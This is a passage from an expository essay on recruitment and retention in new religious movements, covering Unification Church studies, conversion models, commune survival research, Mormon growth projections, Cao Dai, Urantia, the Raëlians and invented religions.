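The 4% combines the probability of joining with the probability of staying. About 8% of Barker's guests joined, and fewer than half of those who joined remained two years later. If 10% actually joined, no more than about 40% of them stayed. In Galanter's smaller study, 9% joined, and fewer than two-thirds of the joiners were still affiliated after one year.

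The sociologists have much the stronger case against the claim made in court that the workshops deprived people of their free will, since people who went through the same programme reacted in very different ways and most of them went home. The counts do less damage to Zablocki's theory, which concerns only people who are already members. Perhaps two in five joiners were still working for the church after two years, and the totals don't show whether they stayed because they were content or because the church had made leaving unbearable.

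According to the summary quoted in the encyclopedia article, 5% of workshop guests were still full-time members after one year. Combined with Barker's other figures, this suggests that about three in eight joiners left in the first year and at least one in five of those remaining left in the second. Members who had lasted a year were apparently less likely to leave than new ones. Zablocki could say that indoctrination had taken effect by then, but the least committed people may have left first, as with Heaven's Gate.

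If more than half of new members left unaided within two years, many of the people whom deprogrammers "rescued" would have done so too. Barker adds that those who escaped from deprogrammers and returned to the church were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Families that waited and stayed in touch probably underestimated the chance that their relative would leave.

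Two years is short compared with how long a spy may serve. Nobody could infer from these studies how many of the 40 people in each 1,000 who stayed that long would have stayed for ten years, let alone the 30 that Myers served. But an intelligence service needs very few recruits. Even if 96% of interested people rejected or abandoned a doctrine, the remaining 4% could include plenty of candidates, if they were willing to hide what they believed.

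### What the people who stayed had in common

These studies describe the people who joined much better than they describe the people who stayed. Barker's interviews come closest to describing the second group, because she drew her sample from a list of current members, and any such list over-represents people who stay. Suppose ten people join a group each year, and five of them leave within a month but the rest stay for ten years. After a decade the list would contain about 50 long-term members and hardly any who left quickly. In Britain in the late 1970s few members had belonged for that long, so the effect was weaker, but her list still over-represented people whom the church suited.

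The members Barker studied were fairly ordinary. Two-thirds of Western members were men, and most were in their twenties. They had not generally come from unhappy homes, and Barker thought some had joined because their families had been happy. Many had gone through a low period somewhat later than usual, in a sort of delayed adolescence. She asked people what ideal they had been pursuing when they first met the church. The answer that best distinguished members from everyone else was that they had been pursuing "something" but did not know what. British members resembled the British control group more than they resembled members in America or continental Europe.

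J. Thomas Ungerleider and David Wellisch found much the same when they tested more than 50 members of controversial groups in 1979. They saw no sign of impaired judgement, but they did notice a "strong ideological hunger". Some clinical psychologists disputed such findings and maintained that membership did produce a recognisable disorder. An undefined longing or a hunger for ideology is not rare among people in their twenties, so these traits would do little to predict who would stay. Members may also have remembered their earlier lives as emptier than they were, since Barker notes that accounts of conversion become more selective with time.

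Galanter's tests have the advantage that he gave them while people were still deciding. Guests who continued after the first two days accepted more of the church's creed, and felt more warmly towards the group, than those who went home. But those who dropped out later were just as convinced, and felt just as close to the group, as those who joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group. With only nine joiners this could be a chance result, although it fits the case of the Finnish shop worker, who met the church within weeks of arriving in a foreign city.

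Even members who stayed for many years could become less committed. By the mid-1980s, most of those who had joined such movements in the early 1970s were approaching 40 and married with children. Barker found them less willing to go on missions far from home, and some who had once submitted to a leader's will now resisted demands for unquestioning obedience. Several Unification Church members were openly circulating critical newsletters.

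The church had far longer to influence members' children than it had to influence weekend guests, yet Barker's later research found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the movement had left it. They had not chosen the doctrine as their parents had.

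## The view that ties and costs hold people, whatever the doctrine

Some scholars think that friendships inside a group, and the sacrifices a person has already made for it, hold people more firmly than ideas do. They argue that a newcomer grows close to a few members, adopts their beliefs, and then gives up so much that leaving would mean losing nearly everything. The doctrine has to be acceptable, but many others would have worked equally well. If this view is right, the doctrine's age should matter little, as it should under the theory of indoctrination.

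### How the first American Moonies joined

In 1962 the sociologist John Lofland began observing a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. They were the Unification Church's first American followers. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) disguises the church and changes everyone's name. A missionary, called Miss Lee in the paper, had come from Korea in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years. By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts and had full information on 15 of them.

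From these cases they drew seven conditions for conversion. The convert:

1. feels acute and lasting tension, usually over a frustrated ambition;
2. sees problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones;
3. has become a religious seeker, dissatisfied with the ordinary churches;
4. meets the group at a turning point, such as a move or a failure at college;
5. has or forms an emotional bond with a member;
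6. has no outside attachment strong enough to interfere;
7. spends time with committed members every day.

Someone who met the first six conditions became a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little for it. Daily contact then turned verbal converts into "total converts", who put their lives at the group's disposal.

Friendship often came before belief. Miss Lee had lived in the Korean founder's house because she enjoyed his company, while she still "could not agree with the message intellectually". Some weeks after Lester, a graduate student, turned his life over to Miss Lee, he admitted that he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect. Her other early converts were two housewives, their neighbour Alice, Alice's husband and his workmate. They professed belief for many months, but became total converts only after Miss Lee moved into Alice's house,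 within a few dozen yards of the others.

One case separates belief from friendship unusually well. A newly married student had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee, but the gatherings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He chose his wife, although he still thought the message was probably true. His belief took months to fade, and during that time he believed roughly what a verbal convert did but didn't act on it.

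The model still gives doctrine a small role. All the converts already believed that spirits intervened in the world and that everything existed for a purpose. But Lofland and Stark saw little else in the group's teaching that suited these people better than the teachings of other unusual religions. The group's main advantage was that its members were present and able to make friends.

Lofland and Stark had derived the seven conditions from the same few people whose conversions they were explaining, so the good fit is weak evidence for the model. Lofland later said he had meant the model as an example of how to study one movement, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society.

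### Friends as recruiters

Stark and Bainbridge looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in *Networks of Faith* (1980), using Mormon mission records from Washington State to compare ways of meeting potential converts. About one contact in 1,000 led to a conversion when missionaries called on strangers, compared with about half when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend.

They concluded that ordinary members did most of the recruiting, by befriending outsiders. *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post by Sean Everton, describes a guide that told Mormons to avoid or play down religion while forming these friendships and to mention their church only later. The church had begun in a similar way. In *The Basis of Mormon Success*, Stark notes that most of the people who joined within days of the original six members were close relatives and friends of those six.

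The gap between one in 1,000 and one in two exaggerates the effect of friendship, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are probably already curious, while those who answer a knock at the door may have no interest. Lewis (2014) also found in *Sects & Stats* that personal networks were not always the main point of first contact, and that the main route into a movement changed as it developed.

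### The test on Nichiren Shoshu

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members kept their homes and jobs. Members chanted to a sacred scroll and tried to recruit others. David Snow took part for a year and a half as a nominal convert. The study combined his observations with 504 randomly chosen testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough information about how the person had joined.

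They rejected five of the seven conditions. Members recalled an average of three personal problems from before they joined, but surveys found that many other Americans had similar troubles. Some members had noticed their problems only after they started chanting. One man said he had thought he was "pretty cool" at the time and learned afterwards that he had been "a total loser". Only 22% had been religious seekers or had looked to the supernatural for solutions. Many had lost a job or separated from a spouse, but when they spoke of a turning point, they usually meant a moment of insight after joining.

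Members' ties to outsiders did not have to be weak either. Leaders urged members to keep up their friendships with outsiders, who might join one day, and some members got on better with their families than before. Snow and Phillips thought that isolation might still matter in communal groups, or in groups that the public regards as peculiar.

They kept two conditions, emotional bonds and intensive interaction. Friends had recruited 58% of the 330 and relatives another 24%. Each new member also had a junior group leader, usually the person who had recruited them, who answered questions, visited them at home and coaxed them to meetings. The movement warned these leaders that a new member who lost contact with them was likely to drop out. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies and likewise found that only bonds and intensive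 interaction seemed indispensable.

Snow and Phillips objected that nobody could attribute conversion to tension without comparing converts with other people. The same objection applies to the conditions they kept. Their testimonies came mostly from active members, and nobody counted the friends and relatives who heard the same invitation and refused. The 82% figure therefore shows how members found the movement, but it doesn't measure how often friendship persuaded people.

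The UFO group that became Heaven's Gate fits the two surviving conditions poorly. Robert Balch and David Taylor, who studied it in the 1970s, found that recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining and got little support from them afterwards. Snow and Phillips answer that these people were already metaphysical seekers, so they had not really converted. This keeps the rule intact by narrowing the meaning of "conversion", since people who left home to follow two strangers had made a large commitment. But the lack of close ties may help explain why the group lost so many members early on.

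Zablocki's 1980 study of communes has better evidence on staying, because he could compare members of the same groups. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports that the strongest single predictor of whether someone left was how many fellow members named that person as someone they loved, with those named more often less likely to leave. Some of the effect may run the other way, if members had already grown less fond of people who were drifting away.

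Kendall Myers only partly fits this account. His wife shared his cause, so he never had to choose between it and his marriage, but she is the only fellow believer he is known to have seen every day. If he needed intensive interaction, one person was enough to provide it.

### Kanter's comparison of communes

Friendship explains why a person might stay with particular people. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter wanted to know why some whole communities lasted when others fell apart. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century, and counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful. She then recorded which communes had used practices she expected to produce commitment, and grouped those practices into six mechanisms.

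| Mechanism | What members do | How it should hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Give up pleasures such as alcohol or sex | They value what has already cost them so much |
| Investment | Hand over property and labour that they can't get back | They would leave with nothing |
| Renunciation | Limit ties to outsiders, and to a spouse or family inside | No other loyalty competes with the group |
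| Communion | Share work, meals, property and ritual | They feel part of a single body |
| Mortification | Confess faults and accept criticism | They judge themselves by the group's standards |
| Transcendence | Submit to a leader or doctrine that inspires awe | Their lives seem to serve something greater |

Sacrifice and investment make staying worthwhile, renunciation and communion create emotional attachment, and mortification and transcendence lead members to accept the group's authority. Kanter found that the successful communes had generally used more of these practices. Even opposite rules could make it hard for couples to put each other before the community. The Shakers forbade sex, while the Oneida Community in New York regarded all its adult men and women as married to one another.

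Several of these practices resemble Lifton's themes, and Zablocki drew on similar ones for his theory of indoctrination and exit costs. Kanter studied how these practices build commitment, without assuming that members had lost the ability to judge.

Kanter's comparison does not show that the practices work whatever the doctrine. Bader and colleagues point out that every commune in her sample that lasted 25 years or more was religious, although she played down the importance of religion. The successful communes therefore differed from many of the failures in both practices and beliefs, and 30 cases are too few to separate their effects.

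### Why a pointless rule can pay

Many strict religions require things that seem to benefit nobody, such as odd clothing or a ban on harmless food. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argues that rational people may gain from such rules. He treats a religion as a club whose members produce benefits for one another. A hymn sounds better when everybody sings, and a sick member gets more help when everybody visits. Free riders weaken the club because they enjoy the singing and the visits but seldom contribute. Leaders can't easily tell which members are half-hearted, but they can check whether members wear the required clothes.

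Suppose a group has 100 members. Fifty are keen and always give ten hours a week, and fifty are half-hearted and give two, so the average is six. Each member receives three points of benefit for every hour of that average, or 18 points, and loses one point for every hour they give. A keen member comes out 8 points ahead and a half-hearted one 16 points ahead, because the half-hearted share the benefits of the keen members' work while giving less themselves.

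The leaders now require everyone to wear strange clothes. Keen members, who seldom mix with outsiders, lose 5 points through embarrassment and missed opportunities. Half-hearted members, who spend most of the week among outsiders, lose 30. They would now be 14 points worse off than if they left, so they leave.

| | Before the rule | After the half-hearted leave |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 50 |
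| Average hours given | 6 | 10 |
| Benefits each member receives | 18 | 30 |
| Cost of a keen member's own hours | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the clothes to a keen member | 0 | 5 |
| Keen member's net gain | 8 | 15 |

The clothes are useless, but the keen members are nearly twice as well off and have more to lose by leaving. A half-hearted person tempted to come back would gain about 30 points but lose 32, and so would stay away. Iannaccone adds that such rules can make outside life less attractive to those who remain, so they put even more time into the group.

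The group has lost half its members, though, and those who left had been enjoying it. If wearing the clothes had taken more than 12 points from the keen members, even they would have been worse off than before.

This calculation does not depend on what the group believes, and Iannaccone applies his model to nonreligious groups too. But the rule in the example removed people who were not keen rather than making anyone keener, so strict groups may have devoted members partly because everyone else has left. This could help to explain why the Unification Church kept so few of its members' children, who had friends and family inside but had never made a sacrifice to join.

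Anthropologists have a related theory called costly signalling. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, Richard Sosis develops William Irons's idea that ritual is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Someone who did not care about the group would be unlikely to fast or give up sex for it, so members can trust those who make these sacrifices, and trust makes cooperation easier. The sign usually has to be visible, so a spy cannot use it. Myers's handlers could judge his commitment by the risks he took, but any sign his colleagues could recognise would have ended his career.

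### Costly rules in religious and secular communes

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the signalling theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century, 30 religious and 53 secular. Communes are a good test because they collapse if members won't work for one another. Sosis and Bressler searched historical records for 22 kinds of costly requirement, including bans on alcohol and meat, limits on sex and on contact with outsiders, fasting, and the surrender of property. They compared the number of requirements each commune imposed with how long it survived.

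The religious communes lasted longer, as other researchers had found. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt reports that 39% of the religious communes among the 200 Sosis studied were still going after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. A 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan, cited by Bader and colleagues, found that 63% of religious communes and 17% of secular ones survived for ten years.

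Religious communes also made more than twice as many demands on their members as secular ones did. Religious communes that demanded more tended to survive longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no difference to survival.

This is the main objection to the view that ties and costs hold people regardless of doctrine. If sacrifice worked only by driving out free riders or proving commitment, it should have helped socialist communes as much as Christian ones.

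Sosis and Bressler drew their explanation from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who thought that ritual gets much of its force from sacred claims that nobody can check. If God has forbidden coffee, no member can show that the ban is pointless, whereas a secular commune has to give a practical reason, which members may reject. Stark and Bainbridge had offered another explanation, which fits their idea of compensators. Religious communes promise their main rewards in the next life, but secular ones promise a better life now, and after a cold winter with poor food members can tell that they have not received it.

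Both explanations give doctrine a role, but neither requires the doctrine to be old. A newly invented doctrine about gods or spirits is as hard to check as an ancient one. The explanations also suggest why Myers could stay loyal to a secular cause for 30 years when secular communes fell apart so quickly. He admired Cuba from Washington and never had to live with the daily results of its revolution.

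Sosis and Bressler's finding has other possible explanations. A commune that lasts for 60 years has more time to add rules than one that fails in three, and it probably leaves fuller records of them, so its survival could explain its longer list of requirements. Most secular communes failed so early that their lifespans varied little, which makes any effect of their rules hard to detect. A founder impressive enough to persuade people to give up sex might also have kept them together without that sacrifice. Henrich, in *Evolution of Costly Displays*, connects sacrifice and commitment through learning: people are more inclined to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it. If he is right, sacrifice helps to spread the doctrine, so sacrifice and doctrine can't be treated as rival explanations of loyalty.

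Bader and colleagues got a different result when they studied modern communes. They traced 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 86% of the religious ones and 78% of the nonreligious ones were still active in 2000. Once they controlled for size, age and land ownership, religion had no significant effect on survival. Neither did joining fees or shared income, their nearest measures of financial sacrifice.

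Their study does not overturn the earlier one. The directory did not include Hutterite colonies or monasteries, which are among the strictest communities in the country, and the researchers could not measure most of the demands that Sosis and Bressler counted. They also did not test whether sacrifice worked differently in religious communes. Adjusting for age may have hidden part of religion's effect, because the religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and religion may have helped them last that long.

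All these comparisons measure how long communities lasted, which can differ greatly from how long their members stayed. A commune of 50 people could survive for a century while losing a fifth of its members every year, as long as it replaced them.

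## Revelations said to come from nonhuman authors: how fast the movements grew and how long they lasted

Readers can find out something about the author of most books, but not about a spirit or an extraterrestrial said to have dictated a scripture. Rappaport's argument about sacred claims suggests that an untraceable author strengthens loyalty, because nobody can catch that author in a lie. It might instead weaken loyalty, since people would presumably like to know where a new doctrine came from before giving up a farm for it. Four movements founded since 1830 provide a rough test.

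| | Latter-day Saints | Cao Dai | Urantia readers | Raëlians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed author | Ancient prophets, whose record an angel delivered | The Jade Emperor and other spirits | Celestial beings | Extraterrestrial scientists |
| Human channel | Joseph Smith | Several mediums in Saigon | An unnamed sleeping man in Chicago | Claude Vorilhon, called Raël |
| Early growth | 280 members in 1830, 68,429 in 1854 | Perhaps 500,000 in four years | A few hundred people in about 30 years | About 55,000 claimed after 30 years |
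| Costs borne | Property, expulsion, deaths | Exile, massacres, prison camps | Mostly time | Mostly small, though some lost jobs |
| Size now | 17.9 million on the rolls, perhaps 6 to 9 million by self-description | Estimates from about 1 million to 6 million | No reliable count | Over 100,000 claimed, with a much smaller active core |

### The Latter-day Saints and their witnesses

Joseph Smith, a farmer's son in western New York, said an angel had led him to an ancient record on gold plates. He named human prophets as its authors, so only the messenger and the method of translation were supernatural in his account. Smith dictated an English text to scribes, often while looking at a stone in the bottom of a hat, and published it as the Book of Mormon in March 1830. He said he had returned the plates to the angel, so readers could not inspect them.

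Joseph Smith offered witnesses as evidence that the golden plates existed. Three men signed a statement that an angel had shown them the plates, and eight more signed another saying that they had handled them. One of the three, Martin Harris, mortgaged his farm to pay the printer. By 1838 all three had broken with Smith, although two later rejoined the church and none is known to have publicly withdrawn his statement. Believers argue that the men must have been honest, since they had good reason to expose Smith after quarrelling with him. If they were honest, their departures show that a person can leave a church while still believing that he saw an angel support its claims.

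The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints grew from 280 members at the end of 1830 to 68,429 in 1854, according to Book of Mormon Resources' *Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints Growth in 2025* (2026). *Growth of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* puts annual growth at 67% in the first ten years, 12% in the 1840s, and an average of between 2% and 4% in each later decade through the 1940s.

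Being a Mormon was dangerous during the years when the church grew fastest. Missouri's governor ordered the Mormons out of his state in 1838, a mob killed Smith in an Illinois jail in 1844, and thousands of his followers then moved to the deserts of Utah. Membership kept rising until the mid-1850s, when drought, grasshoppers and harsh winters struck Utah. Credit for ox-drawn wagons had also run out, so immigrants pulled their belongings across the plains in handcarts, and about 200 of them died.

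It is hard to say how much the book itself persuaded these people. In *Book of Mormon Usage in Early LDS Theology*, Grant Underwood (1984) counted scriptural citations in early Mormon publications and found about nineteen to the Bible for every one to the Book of Mormon. The ratio may understate how much members read the new book at home, since writers trying to convince Bible readers would naturally quote the Bible. Still, it suggests that early Mormons valued the Book of Mormon largely as proof that God had begun to speak again, which a convert could accept without knowing the text well.

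After Smith's death, James Strang claimed to be his rightful successor. In 1845 Strang dug up metal plates of his own in Wisconsin, and like Smith he had witnesses and published a translation. Martin Harris even preached for him briefly. Strang attracted perhaps a few thousand followers, many of whom settled on an island in Lake Michigan. In 1856 disaffected followers shot him, a mob drove his remaining followers off the island, and he died without naming a successor. Perhaps a few hundred Strangites remain.

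Brigham Young, who led the main body of Mormons to Utah, had most of Smith's senior officers, an active missionary programme and a territory where Mormons made up nearly the whole population, though he dug up no plates. Because he also started with far more followers, the comparison can't show which advantage mattered most, but plates and witnesses were evidently not enough to keep a movement large.

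### Stark's growth arithmetic

Rodney Stark, who had studied the first American Moonies with Lofland, made a famous projection of Mormon growth in 1984. He predicted that the church would become the first major world faith to appear since Islam. His method takes the number of members at the start and multiplies it by the same factor for each decade:

members after *n* decades = starting members × (1 + growth per decade)ⁿ

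The church had about 4.64 million members in 1980. If it grew 30% per decade, it would have 6.03 million in 1990, 7.84 million in 2000 and about 64 million in 2080. If it grew 50% per decade, it would have about 268 million in 2080, more than four times as many, even though the growth rate is less than twice as high.

Both rates looked cautious at the time, because the LDS Church had grown by an average of 61% per decade between 1950 and 1980, as Stark pointed out in Deseret News' *LDS Church growing at warp speed, sociologist says*. He later applied the same arithmetic to early Christianity. If there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40, growth of 40% per decade would produce nearly 34 million by 350, so historians need not assume that whole crowds converted at once.

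The table compares his two Mormon projections with the church's own membership figures, in millions.

| Year | At 30% per decade | At 50% per decade | Church's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1990 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 2000 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| 2010 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| 2020 | 13.3 | 23.5 | 16.7 |
| 2025 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| 2080 | 64.0 | 267.6 | – |

For some time, the church's membership exceeded even the higher projection. It was ahead by almost a million when Stark checked in 1996, so he still held to the higher figure for 2080, Books & Culture notes. Membership fell below the 50% line during the 2000s. Deseret News' *14 million Mormons and counting* reports that Stark later said he should simply have predicted "a large religious group, with a significant membership around the world".

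The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025, nearly 3 million more than in his lower projection, which assumed 30% growth per decade and reached 64 million members in 2080. Growth has averaged about 35% per decade since 1980, but most of it came early. Since 2014 the rate has been only about 15%, which would lead to roughly 39 million members in 2080. To reach 64 million, the church would have to grow by about 26% per decade from now on.

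Stewart (2022), in *The End of Growth?*, blames the failed forecasts on the assumption that birth rates, conversions and retention would stay constant. In the 1970s the church added 20.6 to 24.1 children a year for every 1,000 members. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 5.69, and the 2025 report implies about 5.1. Missionaries baptised an average of 7 to 8 converts each per year in the 1980s and fewer than 4 in the late 2010s. The average recovered to nearly 5 in 2025, when the church baptised a record 385,490 converts. Stewart doubts that the general decline of religion explains the slowdown, because the Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists grew much faster in the same period.

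The church's count also includes many people who no longer take part. Stewart quotes an earlier researcher who observed that the church carefully counts those who join but pays no attention to those who leave. If it loses touch with a member, it keeps the record until the person would be 110. Between 1999 and 2018 nearly half of its growth came from Latin America, yet the number of congregations there fell by 109.

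The LDS Church's records have put its members at around 2% of the American population for 20 years, but only 0.9% of adults called themselves Latter-day Saints in the 2025 Cooperative Election Study, according to Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026). The survey included only 161 of them, so the percentage is imprecise, but the survey share has fallen by nearly half over the same period. By LDS Church Growth's (2026) calculation, the American membership rolls also shrank for the first time in 2025, by 186 people. Some of the people leaving had read criticism of the church online.

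Stewart cites a comparison of church records with censuses and surveys outside the United States, in which only 28% of recorded members called themselves Latter-day Saints. If that share still holds and the American survey is about right, roughly 6 million people worldwide would call themselves Latter-day Saints. An older American figure, that 90% of recorded members identified with the church, would raise the total to about 9 million. Either number is remarkable for a religion less than 200 years old, but both are far below 17.9 million.

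### Cao Dai and the spirits of Saigon

Cao Dai grew much faster than the Latter-day Saints. It began in 1925, when three young Vietnamese men in Saigon, then under French rule, tried to contact spirits, partly in the hope of writing better poetry. *A Posthumous Return from Exile* (Hoskins, 2015) describes how they asked questions and a table rapped the floor in reply, with the number of raps giving each letter's place in the alphabet. One early message seemed to come from a local girl who had died unmarried, and they took it as confirmation when they found her tomb. Another spirit signed himself with the first three letters of the Vietnamese alphabet. On Christmas Eve he said he was the Jade Emperor, the supreme god of popular Daoism, and had come to found a new religion.

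By October 1926 Cao Dai's founders had enough support to announce the religion to the colonial government, in a declaration signed by 28 prominent Vietnamese and 245 other followers. Estimates of its membership in the next few years vary widely. Understanding Caodaism's *Cochinchina as a Cultural Precondition for the Foundation of Caodaism* (2016), by a Caodaist writer, collects several of them. In 1928 a movement leader, Le Van Trung, claimed over a million followers, one newspaper printed 700,000, and a journalist at another put the number at about 200,000. The scholar Victor Oliver estimated 500,000 for 1930, counting children, in a colony of 4 to 4.5 million people. The Latter-day Saints took about 90 years to reach half a million. Even the lowest of these estimates would make Cao Dai one of the fastest-growing new religions on record.

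The founders recruited through public séances. Thousands of people attended the inaugural festival in November 1926, where mediums called new disciples forward by name and gave each a poem that alluded, often obscurely, to his own life. Apart from the doctrine, many converts had received what seemed to be a personal message from God in front of witnesses.

They also trusted the people who had already joined. Trung was a businessman and the only Vietnamese member of a French governing council. He was losing his sight and, according to followers, recovered it during a séance, then gave up opium and became vegetarian. Hundreds of officials, teachers and local notables followed him into the religion. Landowners then helped recruit peasants, some of whom may have found it hard to refuse. One sceptical historian suggested that Trung, a former labour contractor, could simply have mustered the crowd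 of 50,000 claimed for the festival.

Jammes and Palmer give another explanation in *The Bible of the Great Cycle of Esotericism*. Saigon already had a network of small temples where Chinese and Vietnamese worshippers received written messages from the gods, usually through a medium holding a beaked basket that traced characters. The founders of Cao Dai borrowed one of these baskets, and their religion later absorbed three of the temple societies. Most converts had heard of the Jade Emperor since childhood and regarded spirit writing as a respectable way to reach him. The organisation was new, but the supposed author of its revelations was more familiar to them than an unknown human prophet would have been. Cao Dai is therefore weak evidence that people will readily follow an unfamiliar kind of author.

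Spirit messages were hard to control because a rival leader could hold a séance and receive different instructions. Branches began to break away by the early 1930s, several with popes of their own. *Spiritism and Charisma* attributes many of the splits to this failure to manage séances, and argues that the main branch came to depend instead on the personal authority of Pham Cong Tac, one of the original mediums. Tac published transcripts in which he argues with God. At one point he asked why women could not become pope if the sexes were equal, but the reply was angry and the session ended.

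Caodaists suffered for their religion. The French exiled Tac in 1941, and Caodai civilians were among the victims of massacres in 1945. After the communist victory in 1975, the government closed most temples, sent many Caodaists to re-education camps and banned séances, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Caodaism Timeline*. Because appointments to high office had required a séance, the movement could no longer replace its senior mediums. Members kept the religion going for two decades before the government began to recognise its branches in 1995, and nearly all of its 1,332 registered temples have now reopened. They did this without accepting any new revelation inside Vietnam, which suggests that families and congregations had become more important than new messages. Most members today grew up in the religion, so its survival is weak evidence of how long the original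 converts would have stayed.

Caodaism's present size is as uncertain as its early growth. The World Religions and Spirituality Project cites a government estimate of 4.4 million for 2014, and EBSCO reports claims of two to six million. But the US State Department's *2019 Report on International Religious Freedom* quotes government figures from January 2018 that put Caodaists at 1.2% of Vietnam's population, or a little under 1.2 million.

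The 2019 census also points to a lower number. It counted 5.9 million Catholics (Luu Ly, *Vietnam Officially Announces National Decline In The Number Of Buddhist Followers*, 2021). They made up 44.6% of all religious adherents (USCIRF, *State-Controlled Religion and Religious Freedom in Vietnam*, 2024), so the total must have been about 13.2 million. Cao Dai, another Vietnamese religion called Hoa Hao and all smaller groups together accounted for 13.4% of that total, or fewer than 1.8 million people. The census probably missed some believers, because Vietnamese who declare a religion may face disadvantages, but its count is still hard to reconcile with 4.4 million.

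### A book without a church and a prophet with a spacecraft

The Urantia Book is the closest case to a test of whether a text from an unknown author can keep followers without much help. William Sadler, a Chicago physician and psychiatrist, said that celestial beings had communicated through a sleeping man, whom he never named. From the 1920s he invited friends and acquaintances to his home on Sundays to hear the resulting papers and submit questions for the beings to answer. A few hundred people took part over about three decades, under a promise of secrecy. The finished book, which calls the Earth Urantia, appeared in 1955 and runs to 2,097 pages on God, the structure of the universe and the life of Jesus.

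These readers had no prophet leading them, and most made few sacrifices. They could buy the book and attend a study group while staying in their existing church. The movement has no agreed membership roll and apparently no reliable independent count, and sales figures don't measure how many buyers finished the book, let alone believed it. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, the readers were mainly an audience cult with some small communities attached.

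Some of them were nevertheless very devoted to the text. The Urantia Foundation, set up in 1950 to preserve it unchanged, spent years in court defending its copyright against other believers. It sued one reader, Kristen Maaherra, for giving away copies on computer disks. Both sides agreed that the words came from celestial beings, but in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the text could be copyrighted because the people who chose the questions and arranged the answers had contributed enough creativity. The foundation lost a later case, and the original English text has been in the public domain since 2001.

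Researchers have also traced many passages in the book to human works that Sadler could have read. This might have exposed a human forger, but the book includes an acknowledgement that its celestial authors drew on more than a thousand human concepts, so the borrowings seemed to believers to confirm how it was written.

Raëlians can meet their prophet, Claude Vorilhon. He was a French motoring journalist who said that an extraterrestrial approached him at an extinct volcano in December 1973 and dictated a message over several days. He taught that scientists from another planet had created life on Earth and that Moses, Jesus and Muhammad had been their messengers. Vorilhon took the name Raël and founded the movement in 1974. Its members ask governments for land to build an embassy for the extraterrestrials.

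The Raëlian movement claimed about 55,000 members in the early 2000s and has since claimed more than 100,000. These totals appear to count everyone who has gone through its initiation ceremony, and no independent census supports them. The sociologist Susan Palmer, who studied the Raëlians for more than a decade, distinguished ordinary members from the Structure, a much smaller, ranked body of active members. Most Raëlians keep their homes and jobs, but a few have risked much more. Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist who ran the company that claimed in 2002 to have cloned a human baby, lost her job at a French industrial firm after her connection with the movement became public. Dozens of Raëlian women reportedly volunteered to carry cloned embryos.

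Many Latter-day Saints and Caodaists kept to their doctrines when governments and mobs punished them for belonging, and some died. This is evidence that an untraceable author does not weaken loyalty. But such an author did not produce this loyalty by itself, since Urantia readers had one too and mostly gave up only their spare time. The Latter-day Saints and Caodaists also had missionaries, officials and whole neighbourhoods of fellow believers, which the scattered Urantia readers lacked.

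All four movements are well known, so the comparison leaves out would-be prophets who attracted few people or none. Dorothy Martin, for example, was a housewife near Chicago who said in 1954 that she was receiving messages from space beings. She had only a small circle of followers, and most historians would never have heard of her if psychologists had not joined her group.

### Religions that admit they were made up

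In all four movements, followers could believe that someone wiser than the human messenger had written the doctrine. Carole Cusack (2010), in *Invented Religions*, studied groups that give up this advantage. Founders usually claim divine revelation or descent from an ancient tradition, but those in her book openly admit that they made their religions up or took them from fiction. She argues that these can still be real religions, because a story can give people meaning, rituals and a community even if everyone knows who wrote it.

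Discordianism began around 1960 as a joke between two young Californians, Greg Hill and Kerry Thornley, who announced that they worshipped Eris, the Greek goddess of discord. In their scripture, *Principia Discordia*, every human being is a pope. Some readers came to treat Eris as more than a joke, and Thornley later said that if he had known it would come true, he would have chosen Venus. Since everyone was a pope, no one could enforce the religion's demands, and Discordians seldom had to give anything up.

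The Church of All Worlds asked its members for some commitment. Tim Zell and Lance Christie, two college students in Missouri, founded it in 1962 after reading Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, whose hero, a human raised on Mars, starts a church. They adopted the hero's ritual of sharing water and organised members into groups called nests, as in the book. Members advanced through a series of circles by study and service, and some lived communally or worked on church land in California. Zell has devoted about six decades to the church. But its membership stayed small, and it collapsed and restarted more than once.

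In 1970 Zell had a vision of the Earth as a single living organism, and the church became a pagan religion devoted to the Earth. Members didn't have to believe that Heinlein's Martians existed, but many sincerely believed in a living Earth, and the novel had supplied rituals and a way of life for that belief.

Jediism, which takes its teachings from the *Star Wars* films, seems to work in a similar way. Markus Davidsen has argued that committed Jedi know George Lucas invented the story but think that the Force, the energy field in his films, resembles something real. They can admit that the characters are invented without giving up the belief that matters to them.

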